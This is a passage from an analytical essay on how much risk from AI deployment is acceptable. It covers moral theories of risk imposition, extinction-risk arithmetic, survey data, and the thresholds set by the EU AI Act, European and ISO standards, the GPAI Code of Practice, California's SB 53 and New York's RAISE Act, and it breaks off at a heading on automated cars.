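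Another objection concerns who bears the risk. Suppose a regulator must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option has the lower expected toll, 0.9 deaths against 1, but it seems unfair to the one person. It also matters who benefits. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses a simplified case in which ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, while the passengers get all the benefits. Each resident has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be hurt, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

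Defenders of limits can answer that a limit may take into account how risk is distributed. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. The people who gain can also compensate those who lose, but the form of compensation matters. If $500,000 would make up for Jeb's injury, an airline could promise that sum to anyone its planes injure, or it could pay all ten million residents 50 cents in advance. Both offers have the same expected value. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb afterwards that his 50 cents had settled the matter, which seems right. Neither offer would do much for Jeb if the debris had killed him.

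Benefits to other people may not cancel a wrong. Endörfer discusses a case in which one man, Bob, is killed to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Contractualists say this is wrong. They hold that an action is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, and they compare people's objections one at a time without adding them up. Bob's objection to dying outweighs any single person's objection to discomfort. By the same reasoning, the minutes a chatbot saves a billion users cannot add up to justify a death. The best reply is that a developer exposes many people to a small chance of harm rather than singling out one person to be killed, and a person's objection to a one-in-a-million risk is much weaker than Bob's objection to certain death.

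### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

These objections assume that someone ends up worse off, either than they were before (a temporal comparison) or than they would otherwise have been (a counterfactual comparison). The American philosopher Robert Nozick used the counterfactual comparison to define full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the act being compensated for had not occurred.

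The hospital example in the first section shows how the choice of baseline affects blame. After the hospital lost many of its nurses, a patient is worse off than in 2021, but she has no complaint against the people who installed the AI system, because she would be in more danger without it. Her complaint is against whoever let the nurses go. In the version where the hospital kept its nurses and bought a better blood test, a patient is safer than in 2021 but has a complaint about the AI system, because the staff would miss fewer cases without the system.

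The counterfactual comparison therefore seems better for assigning blame, but it fails when two companies are each about to release an equally dangerous model. Both can truthfully say that people would have faced the danger anyway. By this comparison, neither company makes anyone worse off, even though everyone is worse off than before the releases.

The choice of alternative also matters to the comparison. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) makes this point about children who die because doctors chose a vaccine that could not save them, when the only other vaccine would have left them alive with a paralysed leg. On a counterfactual account, their complaint is that they lost a life with a paralysed leg, which is presumably weaker than a complaint about losing a life in full health. For an AI model, the alternative might be no release or a safer release six months later, and releasing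 the model now could leave people better off than the first but worse off than the second.

### Why a ban on all added risk fails

Nozick asked how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If no probability is small enough, nobody may drive through a town. But a cut-off is hard to defend too. Nozick noted that the natural-rights tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. Since it sets no minimum size for certain harms, it can't easily set a minimum probability for possible ones.

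One way around the problem is to say that people have a right not to be harmed, whatever the risk was. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a man who flips a light switch at home and, through a freak series of coincidences, causes a flash of electricity next door that burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that the man infringed the neighbour's right even though he was not at fault. This view helps to settle who owes what after an accident, but a regulator has to decide before any accident happens.

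Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two other solutions to the paralysis problem. Defenders of the right can set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, or they can let people override the right if they pay compensation every time. Holm finds serious practical problems with both. The second might require every driver to pay every pedestrian a tiny fraction of a penny. Holm concludes that the paralysis problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless its defenders can give a good account of the threshold.

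Supporters of the baseline test have a better reply, which is that a regulator could apply the strict test only when licensing a new technology. The test would lead to paralysis if it applied to every act, but this limit would exempt everyday acts such as driving to work. The regulator could also count both the risks that the technology removes and those it adds. Automated cars could then pass because they replace human drivers, but a technology that mainly adds a new hazard would still fail.

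The state before deployment was also dangerous, which weakens the case for using it as the standard. People in 2021 had not consented to most of the risks they faced either. Forbidding any increase in a single hazard could preserve a larger danger that the technology would have removed. One reply is that this is a reason to add a limit to the baseline test, so that a system must be no worse than before and also good enough in itself. Another is that imposing a risk, such as by dropping a brick from a high building without looking, differs morally from leaving an old danger in place, even if the probability of injury is the same.

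Delaying a system can also cause deaths. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 500 patients a year and kill 20 others through its mistakes. If the developer spends two years removing those mistakes, 960 more people die than if the hospital had used the tool at once. The improved tool then prevents 20 more deaths a year than the original would have, so it would take 48 years to offset those 960 deaths. This calculation is harder to apply when the benefits are uncertain, particularly if the estimate comes from the company that wants to sell the tool. It also adds up lives across people, so a contractualist would not accept it as a justification to the 20 people killed each year.

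### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tries to preserve a right against risk without banning ordinary activities. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to face risks from other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. A fair exchange can override it. For example, A may endanger B by driving if B may do the same to A. Modern societies also need exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit, so Hansson extends the principle to let others expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking from which she benefits.

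Judging a risk by whether the person exposed shares fairly in the gains differs from using either a limit or a baseline. A risk of one in ten million could fail this test if the person exposed gets nothing from the system that produces it, while a much larger risk could pass if she gets a fair share. Jeb, who lives under the flight paths, does badly if only air travel is considered. But he may benefit from other activities that put other people at risk, such as the trucking that brings him medicine.

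That flexibility makes the proposal hard to apply. A regulator would need to decide how much of society "the system" includes and what counts as an equitable share. If the system is the whole economy, nearly any single risk could pass, because most people gain something from the economy. If it is a single product, people who don't use the product could block it.

### Each person's prospects before the outcome

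Some contractualists avoid the paralysis problem by judging a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. Johann Frick, who developed this approach, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

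Rüger illustrates the argument with a child called Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 has an expected value for her of 8 and Vaccine 2 has one of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same holds for every other child. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctor can tell each of them that the choice was in their best interest at the time. Contractualists who judge by outcomes instead would choose Vaccine 1, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg.

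Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. You have to choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those people disfigured with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's approach then allows one person to die to spare 25 people a lesser injury, only because nobody knows who will die. The objection matters for AI because developers almost never know whom their systems will harm.

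Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, turns the concern for individual prospects into a rule for regulators: permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. In symbols, for every person i:

expected welfare of i with the activity ≥ expected welfare of i without it

This rule resembles a strict baseline test, but it counts benefits as well as risks. A company can therefore meet it by making the activity safer or by passing some of the benefits to those who would otherwise lose. The rule would forbid flights over Jeb's farm until airlines gave him something that at least made up for the risk. It would also make the margin, d, depend on what the exposed people receive in return.

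### A catastrophe that nobody can avoid

Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Nobody could opt out of that risk, and there would be no survivors to compensate. Some tiny probability must still be acceptable. Häggström suggests that even crossing a street has more than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of eventually leading to global catastrophe. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product, although he distrusts calculations that multiply very small probabilities by very large losses.

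The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns that such a figure is dangerous if developers apply it to each release. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

Hansson's test is hard for AI developers to pass. Drivers endanger each other, but most people impose no comparable risk on AI developers. In return, everyone at risk would have to receive benefits, such as medicines or income. A farmer with no internet connection bears the same risk of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco and may benefit far less. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes a stricter principle, that it is wrong to risk harm beyond what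 people could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest example of such harm. But if the principle has no lower limit on probability, it also forbids crossing the street, so it runs into the same problem Nozick raised.

The test of individual prospects can give the opposite answer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

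Suppose someone would live another L years without superintelligence and G years if it arrives safely, and let p be the probability that it kills her immediately. Superintelligence raises her life expectancy if (1 − p)G > L, or p < 1 − L/G. The table gives this limit on p for people of different ages under three assumptions about the benefit.

| Years left without superintelligence | It adds 1 year | It adds 20 years | It adds 1,000 years |
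|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 33% | 96% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 22% | 93% |

If deploying a system must raise everyone's life expectancy, the youngest people determine how much risk is acceptable, because they have the most years to lose. However, the assumed benefit is the hardest figure to check, and it affects the limit far more than age does, since almost any risk would be acceptable if people were assumed to gain 1,000 years.

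Life expectancy also omits much of what people care about. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom wrote there that he would not argue that the paper's perspective is the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

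The choice is usually between deploying now and deploying later. Suppose delaying superintelligence by ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 0.5%. With eight billion people alive, that prevents 360 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the delay. Counting only the lives of people alive today, waiting is better only if superintelligence would have prevented less than 60% of those deaths. Counting years of life instead would favour waiting more, because many of the 600 million would be old, while extinction would also kill every child. Counting future generations would favour it even more.

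### How much AI risk people say they would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Eighty percent said they would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

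That last answer is hard to reconcile with the life-expectancy calculation. Someone with 40 years left who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept up to a 33% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years, even if the catastrophe were certain to kill her. People who refuse a 1% risk must care about something besides how long they live, or distrust the offer. Either way, a developer can't infer their consent from a life-expectancy calculation.

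In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than aviation, based on forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. He counts about 150 aviation deaths a year, so the ratio implies at least 600,000 a year from AI. The aviation figure counts actual deaths, but the AI figure is an average based on the chance of a catastrophe that may never occur, so the ratio is only as reliable as the forecasts. The 94% is also weaker evidence of a precise limit than it seems, because people can want AI to be as safe as flying without knowing how safe flying is.

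The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found in its survey *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of US adults think advanced AI is likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. This measures how much danger people expect, not how much they would tolerate.

### Who may set the limit

Developers have written most of the thresholds now in use. They know their models best, and where the law sets no limit, someone has to choose one before release. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but think regulators have the most legitimacy to define them. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set the tolerable level through democratic processes, and want developers to consult the public in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety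 Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero on this point because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025) calls for independent bodies in government, academia and civil society to help choose the thresholds and check whether a model crosses them. It argues that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough" when the risks fall on everyone. Food and drug manufacturers do not have the final say on the safety of their own products, because they have an interest in selling them. Newman and colleagues do not count industry coalitions as independent, since leading AI developers provide nearly all of the coalitions' funding.

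Their proposal has precedents and some expert support. Government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. The white paper behind the June 2025 call, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey of AI experts in which 51–78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a threshold.

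*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI technologists for setting risk tolerances without democratic deliberation, but also cautions against states that put military goals first. It draws on Chauncey Starr's observation that autocratic and military organisations judge risk more by the survival of the regime than by the safety of individuals. A government that sees AI as a weapon in a race might therefore choose a looser risk limit than its citizens would.

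Asking voters would be more direct, but Häggström thinks their consent would mean little unless AI risk were central to the campaign and the electorate understood it. In the Australian survey, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. These answers support outside control but do not establish what the limit on risk should be.

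Voters in one country also cannot consent on behalf of another. According to the white paper, damage that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic elsewhere. The developer's home country may gain jobs and tax revenue from a model that exposes people with no vote there to risk. An international limit would give those people's governments a say, but countries would have to agree on one figure, and a country that wanted a stricter one could not opt out of the risk.

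## What AI laws and technical standards require

Few AI laws and standards contain a limit on risk. Most tell the developer to set one, and several also rely on comparisons with older models, public information or current practice. None of the main texts requires developers to restore the level of risk that existed before deployment.

### The acceptance clause in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage a system's risks throughout its life. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the clause does not specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable. In practice the provider usually decides, because most kinds of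 high-risk system need only an internal check before sale.

This is a threshold test in which the provider chooses T. Even once risk has fallen to T, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give the system's users the information they need. This resembles the British ALARP duty, except that the clause refers to technical feasibility and does not mention cost.

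Because each hazard has to be acceptable separately, a large improvement on one cannot make up for an intolerable risk from another. This is stricter than the French rail principle, under which only the overall result counts. If Article 9 applied to the tender-scoring model in the first section, its provider would have to show that the risk of prompt injection was acceptable, no matter how much more consistent the scoring had become.

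Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by supplying technical information, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. On a literal reading, the article excludes a serious risk that neither redesign nor technical information could reduce, even though refusing the system might make most sense for that kind of risk.

The article also requires providers to test systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. Providers therefore cannot choose a threshold to fit the test results, but they can still choose a lenient one at the start.

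No provider has to satisfy the acceptance clause yet. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The draft European standard

The Act relies on technical standards for much of the detail. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the law. The relevant text for risk management is *AI Risk Management* (2026, prEN 18228), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Like the Act, it leaves that limit to the provider.

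The draft adds a requirement that providers have a policy for establishing their criteria, a process for setting and updating them, and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. An annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. These provisions should make an arbitrary limit harder to defend, although the draft does not rule out any particular number.

Providers must also consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market. The draft defines this as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. This requirement compares a system with how well other makers control risk today, not with how safe people were before the system arrived. A system could therefore make its users safer and still fall short of good practice.

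The draft is not yet a European standard. National bodies have been collecting comments on it, from 10 May to 9 July in Finland (SFS, 2026) and from 11 September to 11 November in Germany (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts skip the final vote if the comment stage ends positively, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this here, objections to the draft's lack of risk levels may not be addressed until the second edition.

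### International standards and medical devices

The draft's sentence about risk levels closely follows one in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Three other widely used texts also let the organisation choose its own risk limit: ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing an organisation's AI work; ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk; and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

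| Text | Rule on acceptance | Who sets the limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Set objective criteria; the standard does "not specify acceptable risk levels" | The manufacturer | Threshold, with benefits as a possible justification for exceeding it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Have criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" | The organisation | Threshold |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Decide how much risk, and of what type, to take in pursuit of objectives | The organisation | Threshold, as advice only |
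| NIST framework (2023) | The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" | The organisation, within any legal limits | Threshold, as advice only |

Under ISO 14971, a device can be acceptable even if its risk exceeds the manufacturer's own limit. If no further risk reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh the residual risk. Suppose software that reads brain scans misses more strokes than the manufacturer's limit allows, but gets most patients treated an hour sooner. The manufacturer could argue that the faster treatment saves more patients than the missed strokes harm. That argument depends on how hospitals would treat the same patients without the software, so it needs a baseline even though the standard uses a threshold.

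Device regulators may also apply a baseline test. In the United States, most AI-enabled devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The same product can therefore undergo a threshold test inside the company and a comparison at the regulator. The older device is not the same as a pre-deployment baseline, though, because patients may have had no device before the new one was introduced.

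Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate is weak evidence of low risk. An auditor can check that an organisation has risk criteria and applies them, without judging whether the criteria are strict enough. ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 in tying risk to an organisation's objectives, so a company could count a lawsuit as the risk and overlook the injury that led to it. prEN 18228 avoids this by stating that it is not for managing risks to organisations.

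NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and expects laws and social norms to influence it. Its one firmer recommendation is that where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, organisations should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. NIST also notes that systems meant to assist or replace people need some human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish because AI performs tasks differently from people. It treats this as a measurement problem and does not say that matching the baseline is enough.

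### The Code of Practice, step by step

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice.

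A voluntary code adds detail to the law, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The chairs who drafted that chapter say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

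The acceptance procedure set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, works as follows:

1. **Set the tiers.** The provider defines levels of systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model has not reached. The provider describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one.
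2. **Identify and analyse the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider tests the model, describes how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity.
3. **Add a safety margin.** The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers might get around.
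4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The provider applies its criteria to each systemic risk and to the overall risk, and must justify why meeting them makes the risk acceptable.
5. **Proceed or hold back.** The provider may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

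Suppose a provider sets the threshold for a higher tier at 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 52%. In the past, outside testers with better tools have raised such scores by up to 10 points. The provider therefore has to treat the score as 62% and apply that tier's safeguards before release. These figures are invented, since the Code does not prescribe any tasks, scores or margins.

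In symbols, if m is the safety margin, the test is:

R1 + m ≤ T

The margin m makes this test stricter. The margin d in a baseline test, R1 ≤ R0 + d, makes that test more lenient.

The limit need not be a number. The Code by Samwald and colleagues allows a provider to express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", and it requires tiers, margins and safeguards to be "appropriate". It also expects methods that are at least "state of the art", by which it means the forefront of research, beyond best practice, whereas the draft European standard uses the phrase to mean generally accepted good practice. The Code is therefore more demanding about how providers measure risk than about how much risk they may accept.

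The provider decides whether the risks are acceptable, and no regulator has to approve that decision before release. The provider sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions they would stop being acceptable, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office may allow up to 15 more working days if the provider is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

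The Code also addresses conflicts of interest within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the Code divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider can meet this requirement by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This gives the executive a reason to question a release, but he or she still works for the company that wants the release.

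The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model. It can therefore challenge a provider's judgement of acceptable risk, but usually only after release.

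### Comparisons inside the Code

The Code is built around a threshold test, but it also contains a form of baseline test for a "similarly safe or safer model". A provider that shows its new model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model" can skip some of the usual duties. A smaller, cheaper version of a model already on sale is an obvious candidate.

The new model has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

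- The provider does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially.

This is the test R1 ≤ R0 + d, with d close to zero and R0 taken from an earlier AI model rather than the world before AI. The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models and for models on which the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A provider can therefore rarely use a competitor's closed model as its reference.

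A model that qualifies does not need independent evaluation for that risk. Its provider also does not have to give outside researchers free access to monitor that risk after release, and might not have to publish a summary of its risk report. The provider must still decide that the model's risks are acceptable, so the comparison alone cannot justify a release. But independent evaluation is one of the few checks on a provider's judgement, and losing it matters if the reference model was less safe than the provider believed.

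Most reference models must already have passed the full assessment. Models released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can qualify without it if the provider knows them well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. The rail regulation is stricter and accepts only reference systems that would still qualify for approval today. Under the chapter, a provider whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

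Samwald and colleagues exempt a model from the Code's security measures against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is available for free. The baseline here is today's world, including other companies' AI, and it moves whenever someone releases a stronger open model. A company could therefore lawfully stop protecting a model it once had to guard, even though the model hasn't changed.

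The Code's acceptance rules do not mention a competitor's lower standards as a reason to accept more risk, but some companies' own frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that would let them accept more risk for that reason. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German news report, says that after a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office would permit such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It also says the Office had not yet decided how to judge whether a competitor's model was less safe.

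### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and can face a penalty for breaking its framework but not for having a lenient one, which gives it a reason to promise little.

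Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. These figures determine which dangers the framework must address. The law does not set how likely such an incident may be before a developer must hold back a model, so the figures do not provide a value of T.

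The definition also compares a model's output with other sources, excluding risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model", as worded in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A foundation model is a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot. A chatbot's answer does not count if a chemistry textbook contains the same instructions, but it does count if the only other source is a rival company's chatbot.

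This baseline is the information publicly available from sources other than foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one. It resembles a pre-AI baseline but has no fixed date, so new books and websites can expand it. The wording does not settle what happens if someone posts a chatbot's weapon instructions on a public website. The website is not a foundation model, but the instructions came from one, and a court would have to decide whether the baseline excludes such copies.

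The exclusion is also narrow because it covers only information that is already public in substantially similar form. If a model arranges facts from 40 public papers into a plan and corrects a user's mistakes along the way, the plan and the corrections may not be public even though each fact is. The exclusion also does not cover a cyberattack that a model carries out itself, since that is conduct rather than information. A separate exclusion covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

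### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature first tried a stricter approach. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. This would have been a statutory threshold test, but a vague one, because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

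Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to revise it. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The final law omits the deployment ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable.

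A fixed legal limit would have been hard to enforce while estimates of catastrophic risk remain so uncertain. Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies' limits and criticise the weak ones. But the amended law gives New York no general power to block a release because the developer's limit is too high. The original bill might have granted that power.

### Criticism of an undefined standard

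In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), written before the Act became law, legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's original proposal that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, this would require providers to keep spending on ever smaller improvements. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required reasonable judgements about risk and allowed providers to weigh costs and benefits. They also argued that such judgements depend on values, so regulators should give detailed guidance and the people affected should have a say.

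The final Act only partly answers them. It replaces "possible" with "technically feasible" and limits Article 9 to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. But the acceptance clause doesn't require the judgement to be reasonable or give affected people a role in it. A later article, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, also concludes that the Act needs further guidance.

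General-purpose models raise a similar problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the providers still partly define. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and she says nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That claim is somewhat overstated for signatories of the Code, who must explain to the AI Office their acceptance criteria and their decision to proceed, but the public may see only a summary. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without dictating them.

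Different choices also make companies hard to compare. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluation methods, baselines and reporting formats vary between providers. If one company compared its model with an internet search and another used an older chatbot as the baseline, both could report an acceptable risk, and a regulator could not tell from their reports which model is more dangerous.

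Defenders of the open wording can reply that no single number would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device, and that a limit written in 2024 might already be out of date. Leaving room for judgement also allows standards to tighten as practice improves. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code has less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts, and suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a market-led consensus. These arguments are good reasons not to put one number in the Act, but weaker reasons for leaving the level to each provider, since a regulator could set different limits for different uses and revise them, as HSE does for factories and housing.

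### Rights and injuries

Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The draft European standard treats each risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, in *The EU AI Act* (2025), question how well the tools of product safety law can protect fundamental rights. Although an engineer can accept that one brake in ten million will fail, an employer cannot adopt a policy of unlawfully rejecting one applicant in a thousand because of her sex.

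The baseline test has the same difficulty. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men, and an AI system reduces these figures to 7% and 5%. Both groups do better and the gap between them shrinks, so the system passes. A woman the system rejects may still be a victim of discrimination, and it is no defence that the previous recruiters were worse.

European law allows limits on most rights, but not on a few, such as the right not to be tortured. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Courts therefore weigh rights against other interests, but they examine whether a particular interference is justified, and a low average rate of violations cannot establish that.

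The contrast with injuries is also less sharp than critics suggest, because life is a fundamental right too, and regulators still set numerical limits on the risk of death. The best answer is that the law mainly requires a factory owner to take adequate precautions against accidental deaths, whereas an employer wrongs women by treating them worse without justification. The argument against trading is therefore stronger for discrimination than for a privacy breach that happens despite good security.

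An annex to the European standard is meant to address this difference. It covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set acceptance criteria for interference with them. The annex is informative, which means that providers don't have to follow it. But equality and data protection law still apply, so a provider's finding that a risk is acceptable under Article 9 does not make discrimination lawful.

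The Act also bans some practices outright. Since 2 December 2026, for example, it has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. A low rate of harm is not a defence for a banned practice, and neither is an improvement on the situation before deployment.

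## Judging automated cars against human drivers and fixed limits

Regulators have written both tests into the rules for automated cars. R0 is easier to measure here than in most uses of AI because police and insurers hold long records of how often human drivers crash. Its value still depends on which human drivers are chosen for comparison, since average, sober and careful drivers crash at different rates.

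### Human drivers as the legal standard

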